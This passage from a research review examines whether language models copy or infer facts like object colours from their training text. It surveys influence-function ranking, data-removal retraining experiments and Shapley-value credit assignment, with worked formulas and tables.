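| Best precision at 10 | 35% | 26% |

Accuracy fell by only 3.7 and 3.2 points when the supporting text was missing, but these net figures understate the effect. The full models had learned roughly 113 and 660 facts. The filtered models got about 46 and 40 percent of those wrong, but offset much of the loss by getting about 30 and 160 other facts right. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to competition between answers. For example, a model trained on little text about Warsaw is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Some of the losses and gains may also be due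 to chance, because the researchers trained each model only once and gave the paired models their sentences in different orders.

More than half of the learned facts survived the filtering. The models may have inferred them from other text, guessed them from how common each answer is, or learned them from statements that the filter missed, such as "She was born there", which contains neither name. Experiments that replace documents during OLMo's training address this question more directly.

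For the facts that only the full model had learned, Sindlinger and colleagues compared each sentence's influence on the right answer, $q^+$, with its influence on a wrong one, $q^-$:

$$\Delta I(z)=I(z,q^+)-I(z,q^-)$$

For the banana, $q^+$ could be "Bananas are yellow" and $q^-$ "Bananas are purple". The subtraction cancels the influence of text that makes any sentence about bananas more likely, whatever colour the sentence gives.

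For each fact, the researchers then ranked five million sentences together with the sentences removed for that fact. They measured precision at 10, the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that name both entities. TrackStar did best on facts, K-FAC came close and gradient similarity was the weakest, but no method exceeded 35 percent on the Common Corpus sample or 26 percent on Wikipedia. These scores are still far better than chance. If a thousand of the five million sentences named both entities, a random ranking would score about 0.02 percent.

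Most of the top-ranked sentences still didn't contain the fact. With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66 percent named only one of the two entities and 19 percent named both. Some had no verb at all, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues explain that scaling all gradients to the same length gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short sentence. Other sentences contained the relation but not the right entities, such as one naming the capital of a different country.

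The sentence "Paris is lovely in spring" neither states nor implies that Paris is the capital of France. But it can still make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about cities, which helps whenever Paris is right. So a long list of scattered sources supports the inference view only if those sources also contain information that implies the fact.

It is unclear how much of the low precision comes from errors in the scores. The filtering removed many sentences that named only one entity, so some of the 66 percent may have helped the model learn the facts. The same methods did much better on one point of grammar. For constructions like "there are few cars", up to 86 percent of the top-ranked sentences contained the construction being tested, compared with only 30 percent for reflexives such as "himself".

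These were small models with GPT-2's design, trained on about a thousandth of Olmo 3's corpus. The study had only one training run for each condition, so it also can't show how much the rankings would vary between runs.

### Text that states a fact and text that changes the answer

Chang and colleagues trained larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on C4, a collection of web text containing 160 billion tokens. They chose 5,415 facts to test, such as which country Carleton College is in. In one test, they ranked 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia, of which only 2.5 on average stated a given fact.

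They checked whether each ranking's top passages stated the fact. They also gave the finished model one more training step on a top passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar found passages that raised the probability more. Many of TrackStar's passages supported an answer by making a certain name, a common entity or a type of relation more likely, as in the experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues.

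The extra training step is computationally feasible, but it doesn't measure what the model originally learned from a passage. If a model already gives "yellow" a probability of 0.99, training it on "bananas are yellow" again can hardly raise that probability, even if an earlier copy of the sentence taught it the colour.

The results also depend heavily on how many passages a method searches. Chang and colleagues tested TRAK, an older influence method. For each fact, they divided one by the rank of the first passage that stated it, then averaged the results. TRAK scored 0.401 when it picked these passages out of about 300 others, but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million.

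Ruis and colleagues ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematics problems. The models, from Cohere's Command R series, have 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and share the same pretraining data. For 40 factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55 percent of the time for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger one. Answers to the mathematics problems almost never appeared in the top documents, which instead often showed how to solve that type of problem. A document that influenced one calculation tended to influence others of the same type, while each factual question depended on a largely separate set of documents.

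This suggests a test for colour. If a model copies colours from text, the documents that influence "yellow" for bananas should have little influence on "red" for passata. If it infers them, the same gardening guides and recipes should influence its answers for many fruits and vegetables. Pages that list the colours of many foods could produce the same pattern, so someone would have to read the documents to check which kind they are.

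The two studies disagree about the effect of model size. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages were more likely to state the fact as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, whereas the larger of Ruis and colleagues' two models had fewer answers in its top documents. The difference may come from the range of sizes or from the questions, only 16 of which were the same for both Command R models. Ruis and colleagues also searched only a sample of 5 million pretraining documents, which may not have included the ones that taught a model a fact.

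A statement can also rank poorly because the model learned it well. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, explain this with the standard loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the next word. Its gradient equals

$$\nabla L=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{odds}}\qquad\text{with}\qquad L_{\text{odds}}=-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When the model predicts a sentence's colour word with a probability of 0.99, the factor $1-p$ is 0.01. At a probability of 0.5, the factor is fifty times as large. A finished model can usually predict "yellow" easily in "Most bananas are yellow", so the formula may give this sentence little influence, even if it contributed a lot earlier in training.

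Yu and colleagues measured such errors by training Qwen3.5-4B on documents about invented facts, which the model could not have learned elsewhere. When they increased the number of documents about each fact from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that TRAK found fell from about 90 percent to less than 10 percent, and the share that EK-FAC found fell from 70 percent to 45 percent. Adding unrelated documents with the same wording as the questions reduced TRAK's share almost to zero. BM25 did well throughout, partly because the invented facts contained distinctive words.

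Two changes together increased the share of the right documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. The first was to use the gradient of $L_{\text{odds}}$, which lacks the factor $1-p$. The second was to score each document by its few most influential tokens instead of averaging over all of them. The model learned the invented facts in a short round of extra training, so it is unclear whether the changes would help as much with pretraining text.

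### Indirect evidence for grammar

The best evidence that influence functions can find indirect evidence comes from a study of grammar. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied fifteen grammatical patterns, including the rule that makes "most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" correct and "noticed herself" wrong. They trained five models of about 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it and selected the 60,000 most influential sentences from the rest, about 2.5 percent of the corpus.

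They then retrained each model without those 60,000 sentences and compared it with models trained without 60,000 others, which were either random sentences of the same length with similarly common words or sentences that BM25 had chosen for their vocabulary. For all fifteen patterns and all five models, removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, by 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. It also reduced accuracy more than removing the sentences chosen by BM25.

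The influential sentences were specific to each pattern. Removing them lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on other patterns by 0.3. At the median, they were 4.7 times as likely as random sentences to have some of the structure that defined the pattern. Shared vocabulary explained much less.

For the five patterns with enough direct evidence, Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern itself, which did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. But they chose the direct sentences at random and the indirect ones by their influence, so the comparison doesn't show that indirect evidence is generally more important.

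Retraining makes this study more convincing than a ranking alone, because the scores predicted a measurable effect on questions the researchers had not used to calculate them. It also shows that influence functions can identify an important group of sentences even if their estimates for single sentences are poor. But many sentences can contribute to a rule about "themselves", because it applies to thousands of nouns, while far fewer are relevant to the colour of passata.

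### Tracing a concept or part of the network

Influence scores for a single question tend to favour passages with similar wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the answer with a direction in the model's internal vectors, such as one found by a linear probe. If $f_v(x)$ measures how strongly prompt $x$ activates direction $v$, a passage's score is

$$I_v(z)=\nabla f_v(x)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

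Kowal and colleagues tested this on models that had become generally harmful after extra training on narrow sets of bad examples, such as incorrect medical advice. They removed the highest-scoring examples and repeated the extra training. This reduced the harmful behaviour at least as well as removing the examples chosen by standard influence functions. A simpler version, which only measures how strongly each example activates the direction, was about twenty times faster and often did nearly as well.

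For colour, the direction could come from a probe that separates yellow things from others. The method would then search for text that strengthened the model's representation of bananas as yellow, whatever its wording. A general direction for yellow might also pick out passages about taxis and daffodils, so researchers would need to apply it to prompts about bananas and compare the results with those for other objects. Kowal and colleagues used small sets of examples for extra training, and their method has not been tested on the pretraining text from which a model learns colours.

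In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) connect training text with parts of a network more directly. They calculate the text's influence on a single component, using only that component's parameters. Most of their experiments concern induction heads, attention units that continue a repeated pattern. For example, if "Anna Berg" appears earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Berg" more likely the next time "Anna" appears.

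Removing at most 10 percent of the training examples, chosen for their influence, delayed the formation of these heads in Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. Repeating the same examples sped it up, while removing or repeating random examples had little effect. Many of the influential examples were highly repetitive, such as computer markup. But the heads eventually became about equally strong in all these models, and they began to form even when the researchers randomly excluded 95 percent of the examples. So influential text can affect how quickly a mechanism develops without being its only possible source.

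The same method could test whether the middle-layer MLPs that enrich the vector for "banana" learned "yellow" from statements of the fruit's colour or from recipes. That would answer a question activation patching leaves open, although a colour fact may depend on fewer passages than an induction head does.

### Applying the methods to how things look

No published study appears to trace a text-only model's visual commonsense knowledge to its training text. The closest work is on models that take both images and text. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) traces their outputs to phrases and image regions in training examples, and reports that visual evidence can substantially change which examples score highest. This doesn't show how a model could learn colours without pictures, so we have to judge how well the results on names and grammar apply to visual knowledge.

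Colours should be harder to trace than the facts in BEAR. The word "yellow" appears in sentences about taxis, daffodils and road signs, and these could make it a more likely answer to any question about colour. With only eleven basic colours to choose from, such general preferences can produce many correct answers. Comparing "yellow" with "purple" for bananas removes only some of this effect, because "yellow" is the more common word. A study could also compare the two colours for an object that is usually purple, such as an aubergine. If a passage makes "yellow" more likely for both objects, it probably makes the word more likely in general rather than teaching the model the colour of bananas.

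Everyday objects also lack the distinctive names that make places and people easy to search for. A search for "Poland" will find most sentences about the country, but a search for "banana" will miss sentences that call it "the fruit", "the bunch" or "it". It will also return passages about banana republics, just as a search for "orange" will return passages about the colour. Filters for named entities can use lists of alternative names, but a filter for everyday objects would have to interpret the text and would make more mistakes.

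A capital city has one correct name, but a banana's colour can vary. Zhang and colleagues note that bananas are typically yellow or green. The sentences "These bananas are still green" and "Wait until the bananas are no longer green" both link bananas with green, but the second also implies that they change colour as they ripen. An influence score for "yellow" doesn't show whether the model learned the link with green or the change in colour, so people have to read the highest-scoring passages, preferably without knowing the scores.

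The experiment on grammar offers the best design for such a study. Researchers could remove the passages that state the colours of several hundred objects, identify the most influential passages that remain, and retrain the model without those as well. They would compare the result with what happens when they instead remove random passages about the same objects, or passages chosen by BM25. If only the influential passages made a difference, and most of them implied the colours, that would be good evidence for the inference view. If they mostly contained colour words in unrelated contexts, the model's earlier success would be due more to general preferences for certain words.

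Relative size may be easier to start with than colour. Very few sentences say that a lion is larger than a book, so a filter for direct evidence would have little to remove and could make few mistakes. The influential passages would have to come mainly from text about lions or books separately, such as an account of a lion dragging a buffalo or a description of a book that fits in a pocket. Researchers could then check whether those passages contain information about size or only mention the same animals and objects.

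## Does the knowledge survive when the text that states it is removed?

An influence score only estimates how a model would have turned out if it had been trained without a passage. Retraining the model on altered text is the most direct test of whether the text caused the knowledge, because researchers control what changes.

Some of these experiments alter specific sentences or documents, such as those that state a particular fact, to see whether the model can learn the fact without them. Others change the share of the corpus made up of one kind of text, such as computer code or descriptions of scenes, to see which abilities depend on it.

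### What a removal experiment compares

*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) explains the removal method with an example from grammar. The experimenters delete every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "the bananas in the bowl are ripe". They train one model on the remaining text and another on the full corpus, then test how well each judges sentences of the deleted type. A small difference in accuracy suggests that the model trained without those sentences learned the rule from other sentences.

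For facts about colour, let $A(T)$ be the accuracy of a model trained on the corpus $T$, let $D$ be the direct evidence, and let $R$ be an equally large random selection of other text. The effect of the direct evidence is

$$\Delta=A(T\setminus R)-A(T\setminus D)$$

Both models in this comparison learn from the same amount of text, so $\Delta$ leaves out any harm that comes just from having a smaller corpus. To express how much of the knowledge survives, we also need $A_0$, the accuracy that a model can reach without having learned the facts, for instance by always guessing the most common colour:

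$$s=\frac{A(T\setminus D)-A_0}{A(T)-A_0}$$

If accuracy falls from 90 to 60 percent and guessing gives 30 percent, $s$ is 0.5. A value near 1 means that the remaining text was enough to teach the facts. The original model, which had both recipes and plain statements to learn from, may still have relied on the statements. The filter may also miss some statements, as it may have done in the experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues.

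### Replacing documents that contain both halves of a fact

Nadkarni and colleagues tested facts such as Paris being the capital of France on two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The models had to choose the right answer from a list of candidates. The experiment had four steps:

1. Find facts that the model has just learned. It must have answered wrongly at every earlier checkpoint, and correctly from this one up to a fixed later point in training.
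2. Search the stretch of training text just before that checkpoint for documents that contain both names, here "Paris" and "France".
3. Replace them with unrelated documents from the next stretch, nearly always of exactly the same length.
4. Go back to the checkpoint at the start of the stretch and repeat the training on the altered text.

The researchers did this for two stretches per model, each with 62 to 367 newly learned facts. They repeated every run five times because even identical text produced slightly different models, which they attribute to random variation that arises when many processors share the work.

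The replaced documents made up 0.5 to 4.7 percent of each stretch, or 1.0 to 8.5 percent of its tokens. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell for both models and both stretches, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that type of fact. Accuracy on all other facts hardly changed. The researchers also tried replacements that expressed the same relation for other names, such as the capital of a different country. These had much the same effect as unrelated documents, so the drop came from losing text about the particular pair.

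In the opposite experiment, the researchers moved documents containing both names from the next stretch into the earlier one. The models then learned many, but not all, of the facts sooner.

Documents that contain both names are therefore one cause of the learning, but not the only one, so the model does not learn every fact entirely from statements it has just processed. This result is weaker evidence against copying in general, because the model had already processed a great deal of other text.

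### What earlier text may have contributed

The altered stretches were short compared with the training that came before them. The last column of this table assumes that every training step uses the same amount of text.

| Model | Steps with altered text | Share of training up to that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 1,500–2,000 | 25% |
| 1 billion parameters | 2,500–3,000 | 17% |
| 7 billion parameters | 2,000–2,150 | 7% |
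| 7 billion parameters | 3,000–3,150 | 5% |

If documents that pair Paris with France occur at a steady rate, the researchers removed at most a quarter of the ones the model had processed by then, and in one case only a twentieth.

The model still answered wrongly at the start of the stretch, so the earlier documents had not been enough by themselves. But a model improves quickly at almost everything this early in training. It may already have weakly linked Paris to France, then become able to use that link as it got better at answering questions. The knowledge would then come from the earlier statements, even though the correct answer appeared only after the statements in the latest stretch had been removed.

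Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that the remaining accuracy may come from earlier documents, from a chain of facts in different documents that connects two names, or from other names that the model represents in a similar way. The experiment can't show whether the model copied the connection from an earlier statement or inferred it from indirect evidence through a chain of facts.

Searching for two names is also a rough way to find direct evidence. It misses "Paris is the French capital", which doesn't contain the word "France", and it finds many documents that mention both names without saying how they are related. The researchers had GPT-5 check samples of the documents matched to questions across all their knowledge experiments. Between 10 and 61 percent contained enough information to answer the question correctly, depending on the question set and search method. Human judgments agreed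 only moderately with GPT-5's.

### Removing every mention

The researchers then replaced every document that contained either name, and the models did not learn the chosen facts at all. An article about museums in Paris that never mentions France can't easily state that Paris is the capital of France, so documents with only one of the names seem to matter too. That would fit the inference view, although some of these documents did contain statements of the facts that the search for both names had missed.

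The replacement affected 17.3 to 43.7 percent of the documents and 28.2 to 53.4 percent of the tokens, and changing so much text might disrupt learning in general. The stable accuracy on other facts is evidence against this, but newly learned facts are probably easier to disrupt than facts the model learned long ago. A better comparison would replace the same number of random documents and test the same newly learned facts.

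*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison of this kind, using Persian text. The researchers started with a 572-million-parameter model trained on English text and computer code, and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They trained one model on each version of the Persian text. They tested 500 facts, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton, by having the model choose the right answer from five plausible ones.

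| Persian training text | Share of tokens removed (%) | Accuracy in Persian (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 | 46.6 |
| Without random sentences | 7.79 | 47.2 |
| Without sentences that name both subject and answer | 0.61 | 40.0 |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 8.50 | 32.4 |
| No training on Persian | – | 26.0 |

Removing random sentences did no harm, so losing text in itself can't explain the lower scores. The researchers use the 26.0 percent scored by the model without Persian training as their baseline, rather than the 20 percent expected from guessing among five answers. With that baseline as $A_0$, about 68 percent of the knowledge survived the removal of sentences that named both subject and answer, and about 31 percent survived the removal of every sentence that named the subject.

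Much of that 31 percent probably came from English. After the researchers removed every Persian sentence about the subjects, the model correctly answered 39.9 percent of the Persian questions whose facts it knew in English, and 24.4 percent of the others. The same problem would affect a study of colour. Deleting "bananas are yellow" from the English part of a corpus would leave the Spanish and German versions, although a small model may make little use of them.

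English explains less of what survived when only the sentences naming both the subject and the answer were removed. Of the facts this model got wrong in English, it still answered 30.1 percent correctly in Persian. Oji and colleagues suspect that it learned these from documents that name the subject and the answer in different sentences. For example, a biography might say that Einstein moved to Princeton in 1933 and, in the next sentence, that he died there. A sentence-by-sentence filter can't catch this kind of direct evidence, so the high survival rate doesn't favour inference over copying.

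The choice of wrong answers also affects how much knowledge seems to survive. With every mention of the subjects removed, accuracy rose from 32.4 to 42.4 percent when the researchers took the wrong answers at random from other facts of the same type. A model can rule out Berlin, for instance, if a Persian name suggests an Iranian city. In a colour test, a model that knows only that bananas are fruit could easily choose yellow over grey, so green would be a better wrong answer.

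The replacement text can also affect the result. In another version, the researchers replaced each removed sentence with a neutral one containing the subject's name. Accuracy fell to 28.0 percent, lower than when they simply deleted the sentences. They suggest that the neutral sentences gave the model a shallow Persian representation of each name, or that so much repetition harmed it. Replacing every statement about a banana's colour with a neutral sentence about bananas might therefore affect the model in ways that deleting the statements would not.

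### Questions about general knowledge

Facts about named people and places are a poor substitute for knowledge of everyday things. Nadkarni and colleagues came somewhat closer to everyday knowledge with school and exam questions, such as what herpetologists study or what happens to the air in a balloon when someone squeezes it. Many of these questions have no pair of names to search for, so they used BM25, the word-matching formula, to find the thousand most relevant documents for each question and replaced them with the least relevant documents from the next stretch.

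Accuracy on newly learned answers fell in all six comparisons, by between 12.7 and 41.5 points. On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 84.8 to 46.8 percent. No score fell below 46 percent, while always giving the most common answer would score at most 28 percent. A method that matches documents by meaning, using vectors, had a smaller effect in every case. GPT-5 judged fewer of the documents found this way to be relevant, so the method may just have been worse at finding evidence of any kind. The larger effect of text that shares the question's words is therefore not clear evidence of copying.

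Changing single words can also alter what a model learns. In a separate experiment on gender bias, the researchers swapped the pronouns in documents that mention jobs the model associated with men or women, for example from "he" to "she". They changed less than 1 percent of the tokens, and both models became less biased. The pronouns didn't need to refer to the person with the job, so this result supports the idea that models learn by word association. It also makes it more plausible that changing "yellow" to "blue" near the word "banana" would shift a model's answer, as the copying view predicts.

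### Learning a phrase from its relatives

The clearest evidence that a model can learn a pattern without direct examples comes from grammar. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which "a" comes before a plural noun. Their corpus of 100 million tokens contained 2,448 detected examples, about one in every 5,000 utterances. They trained three models from scratch on text that included these examples and three on text without them, adding other text to keep the number of tokens the same.

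To pass a test item, a model had to score the correct phrase higher than each of four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" or "beautiful five days". Random choices in the four comparisons would pass $0.5^4$, or 6.25 percent, of the items. Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70 percent, and those trained without an example passed 47 percent. By the formula above, about 64 percent of the ability survived. Simple programs that predict a word from the one or three words before it passed none, so short word sequences can't explain the result.

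Examples the filter missed probably can't explain it either. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, the filter found 17 of 18 examples. To test the effect of a few hundred stray examples, they also replaced 300 of the original phrases with versions in the wrong word order, and the models' scores hardly changed.

Misra and Mahowald then looked for the text that had made up for the missing examples. They also removed other kinds of text, including phrases like "a few days" and sentences that treat a quantity as singular, like "six months is a long time". Models trained without these assigned lower probabilities to the unseen phrases. Removing at least as much random text had less effect. Phrases such as "the usual forty dollars fine" look more similar to the missing examples, but removing them made almost no difference.

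This supports the inference view more strongly than the experiments on names do, because it identifies indirect evidence and shows that the model learns less well without it. But the related phrases mattered much less when the corpus also contained examples of "a beautiful five days" itself, and indirect evidence about colour may likewise matter less when the corpus also states the colour directly.

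Other work on grammar has less favourable results. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) added sentences with invented words instead of removing real examples, so the corpus couldn't contain any leftover evidence about those words. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, models learned how to use such a word from direct examples but failed to generalise from indirect ones. They therefore ask how much of the success in removal experiments comes from text that the filters missed.

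Even if models generalise in grammar, the results probably apply better to properties that objects of one kind share, such as birds having feathers, than to colours.

### Changing the kinds of text

*Learning to See Before Seeing*, by Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), examines which kinds of text prepare a language model to work with pictures. The researchers divided their training data into sixteen sources, including web pages, literature, food, law, mathematics and computer code. For each source, they trained a separate 3-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens, without any images.

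They then connected each model to a vision encoder and trained it on a million captioned images, followed by 3.5 million examples of questions and instructions, more than half of which included images. Finally, they tested it on sixteen sets of questions about pictures, in four groups:

- general questions about what a picture shows
- questions that need scientific or mathematical knowledge
- questions that involve reading text and charts
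- "vision-centric" questions, such as counting objects or judging how they are arranged in space

The best models on the vision-centric questions were trained on code, mathematics, academic writing, the arts or food, and all of them scored above 42 percent. The model trained on web pages did best on general questions and on reading text and charts, where none of the more specialised sources consistently helped.

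The researchers had another language model label passages of 1,024 tokens by content. Some labels covered reasoning in code, mathematics or science, and others covered visual description, including one for properties such as colour, size and shape. They then trained models on mixtures that were 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent one type of text.

The average score kept rising with the share of reasoning text until that share reached about 75 percent of the training data. Visual description helped at first, but its benefit levelled off quickly. Among thirty mixtures of the two, the best had about 60 percent reasoning text and 15 percent visual description.

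Han and colleagues conclude that text gives a model two separate abilities. The general ability to reason comes mainly from code, mathematics and science, and carries over to pictures. The ability to perceive what a picture shows has no single source and seems to come from varied text. Further tests fit this division to some extent. With three vision encoders, more reasoning text improved scores on tasks that require reasoning, but results on perception were inconsistent. Leaving out image questions that train perception lowered scores most on general questions and on text and charts.

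If reasoning text improves what a model can do with pictures, that fits the inference view, since the improvement can't come from descriptions of how things look. The quick levelling off doesn't rule out copying, because a model that copies could produce the same pattern. At 25 percent, the training data includes 7.5 billion tokens of visual description, which may be enough to state the colours of most common objects many times over, in which case further repetition would add little.

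### How much the scores can show

These experiments provide little evidence about how text-only models learn colours, because Han and colleagues tested the models only after training them on images. A model could have learned from those images that bananas are yellow. Most of the questions are also about a particular picture rather than how things usually look.

The labels are also too coarse to isolate statements about colour. The labelling model was instructed to mark only a passage's significant content, so a recipe that mentions a yellow banana once might not count as visual description. A mixture that excludes all text labelled as visual description may therefore still contain many statements about colour.

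All thirty mixtures scored close together, between 30.7 and 32.7 percent. The best had 60 percent reasoning and 15 percent visual description, and the one with 70 and 15 percent scored 32.6. The researchers used the same random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training, for all their experiments, so we can't tell whether the same mixture would come out on top with a different seed. The broad pattern is more convincing than the exact proportions because it appears in several series of models.

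The division into two abilities rests partly on correlations across 105 models. Scores on general questions correlated at 0.37 with scores on text and charts, and scores on knowledge questions correlated at 0.33 with scores on vision-centric questions. Squaring these figures shows that the models' ranking on one group of questions accounts for only about 14 and 11 percent of the variation in their ranking on the other. The correlations between perception and reasoning tasks were weaker or slightly negative. The data therefore suggest at least two abilities, but they could equally suggest four that are only loosely related.

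A larger test by the same researchers makes the division less convincing. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. One used the mixture that had worked best for language tasks, with about 33 percent reasoning and 22 percent visual description. The other used a mixture chosen to suit both language and pictures, with 52 percent reasoning and 15 percent visual description.

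| Type of question | Language mixture (%) | Balanced mixture (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 46.92 | 49.59 | 2.67 |
| Text and charts | 21.49 | 23.63 | 2.14 |
| Scientific and mathematical knowledge | 28.35 | 29.02 | 0.67 |
| Vision-centric | 46.31 | 46.59 | 0.28 |
| Average of all tests | 37.32 | 38.64 | 1.32 |

The model trained on the balanced mixture did better overall, even though the mixture had less visual description. Its gains were largest on the two types of question that the researchers associate with perception. If the extra reasoning text were responsible, the gains should have been largest on the knowledge and vision-centric questions instead. The model was also better at predicting ordinary text, so it may just have been a better language model in general.

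Han and colleagues also asked models to explain their answers to questions about pictures. As the share of code in the training text rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of explanations that another language model judged sound rose from 4.5 to 9.5 percent, and the explanations became more than six times as long. This is only weak evidence that the models had learned to reason about what they saw, because more than 90 percent of the explanations were still judged unsound, and the researchers acknowledge that the added length may partly reflect the style of code.

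For colour, the kind of text may matter more than these experiments suggest, since CaptionBERT far outperformed BERT after training on image captions without the images.

### Removal experiments on colour

Few researchers have used retraining to study visual commonsense knowledge in language models. The closest experiment seems to be by Norlund, Hagström and Johansson, who removed captions that mentioned both a listed object and a colour word. About 47 percent of BERT's knowledge of the objects' colours survived, by the same formula as before.

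That figure is lower than the 68 percent for facts in Persian and the 64 percent for the rare phrase, but the three aren't directly comparable because the filters, models and tests differ. It also doesn't show that BERT inferred the colours, because BERT's original corpus may have stated many of them. No published experiment appears to have removed statements about the colour, size or shape of everyday things from a language model's entire training text.

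## Why the source of a single colour fact is hard to isolate

The first difficulty in removing the text that taught a model "bananas are yellow" is that there is so much of it. The one-parameter model described earlier learned from ten sentences about a banana's colour, eight ending in "yellow" and two in "green". If it learned from 10,000 sentences in the same proportions, removing one "yellow" sentence would raise the loss on "yellow" by about 0.000025, which no experiment could detect. "Green" would become the more likely answer only after more than 6,000 of the 8,000 "yellow" sentences were removed.

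### Scores for single sentences and effects of groups

Adding up the influence scores of single sentences doesn't solve this, because the sum ignores how much the sentences overlap. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for every pair of examples, which is positive if both move the model's answer in the same direction and negative if they move it in opposite directions. In the one-parameter model, if the removed "yellow" sentences make up a share $x$ of the corpus, their single scores sum to $0.25x$ and the pair terms add $0.125x^2$. The table compares the estimates with and without the pair terms to the exact result of retraining.

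| "Yellow" sentences removed | Exact rise in loss | Sum of single scores | Sum with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000025 | 0.000025 | 0.000025 |
| 4,000 | 0.182 | 0.100 | 0.120 |
| 6,000 | 0.470 | 0.150 | 0.195 |
| 8,000 | No limit | 0.200 | 0.280 |

The correction helps a little, but both estimates fail when the removal is large enough to change the answer. Heo and colleagues had better results on six combinations of datasets and small models, none of them language models. Their scores tracked the effect of retraining without a group much more closely than the plain sum did.

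*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) analyses an extreme case in which any one example from a group teaches the model everything the whole group can. If the group has at least two examples, removing any single one has no effect, so each gets a score of exactly zero even though the model needs at least one of them. In such a case, a researcher who tested the sentences about bananas one by one would find that none of them appeared to have taught the model anything.

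The reverse can happen when a model combines facts. Suppose a model can infer that passata is red only if its corpus includes both statements that cooks make passata from tomatoes and statements that tomatoes are red. Removing either kind of statement eliminates the ability, so each seems to be fully responsible for it. Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge that if a model builds up a property this way, no set of filtered sentences fully isolates it.

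### Two routes to the same answer

Direct and indirect evidence can also stand in for each other. Suppose that a model trained with only the direct evidence about a set of objects gets 90 percent of their colours right, and one with only the indirect evidence gets 80 percent. If the two routes fail independently, a model with both gets

$$1-(1-0.9)(1-0.8)=0.98$$

Removing the direct evidence then lowers accuracy by only 18 points, although that evidence alone could have produced almost all of the accuracy. If a model with neither kind of evidence gets nothing right, how much accuracy falls when each kind is removed depends on which is removed first.

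| Order of removal | Points lost with the direct evidence | Points lost with the indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct evidence first | 18 | 80 |
| Indirect evidence first | 90 | 8 |
| Average | 54 | 44 |

The averages in the last row are Shapley values, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory. If $v$ is the accuracy that a set of evidence produces, the value of the direct evidence $d$ alongside the indirect evidence $i$ is

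$$\phi_d=\tfrac12\big[v(d)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(d,i)-v(i)\big]$$

With more kinds of evidence, the average covers every possible order. According to *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024), this rule is appealing because it is the only one that gives no credit to examples that never make a difference, gives equal credit to examples with equal effects, makes the credits add up to the total, and lets researchers add the credits for several questions together.

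*Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) points out that the computation needed for exact Shapley values grows as $2^n$ for $n$ items. Three kinds of evidence need models trained on eight different corpora, and ten kinds need 1,024. For 8,000 separate sentences, the number of corpora has more than 2,400 digits.

The values also depend on how researchers sort the evidence. If they divide the indirect evidence into recipes and paint catalogues, and either of these alone gives the same 80 percent as both together, the direct evidence falls from 54 points to 42 and the other two get 28 each, even though the text and the model are the same. Copies have a similar effect. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) proves that duplicating an entire training set halves the total credit of the originals, because the copies take the other half.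 Web pages often copy each other, so the credit of an encyclopedia's sentence about bananas would depend partly on how many sites had reprinted it.

I think Shapley values are a reasonable way to divide payment for data, but they don't show whether a model copied or inferred a colour. A 54 to 44 split could come from a model that did both for every object, or from one that copied the colours of some objects and inferred those of others.

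Wang and colleagues also developed a version that avoids retraining. It adds up each example's estimated effect on the loss at every step of one training run, so the result depends on the order of the text. When they applied it to a small GPT-2, the estimated contribution of general web pages to predicting a passage of mathematics was positive at first, then negative, and eventually close to zero. If a model had read many plain statements about bananas before the recipes, the method would probably give the recipes little credit, because the model could already predict "yellow". The recipes would get more credit if the model read them first.

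### What a filter leaves behind

All these calculations assume that researchers can find the direct evidence. The simplest filter deletes every sentence that contains both "banana" and "yellow", and the invented examples in this table show how it would go wrong.

| Text in the corpus | What the filter does |
|---|---|
| "The bunch on the counter had turned golden." | Keeps it, because it contains neither word |
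| "He drove a banana-yellow convertible." | Deletes it, though it describes a car |
| The description "yellow fruit in a bowl" next to a file called banana.jpg | Keeps it, because the two words are in different parts of the page |
| A web page's style sheet that gives "banana" the colour code #FFE135 | Keeps it, though the code mixes full red and nearly full green with a little blue, which makes yellow |
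| "Les bananes sont jaunes." | Keeps it, because it is in French |

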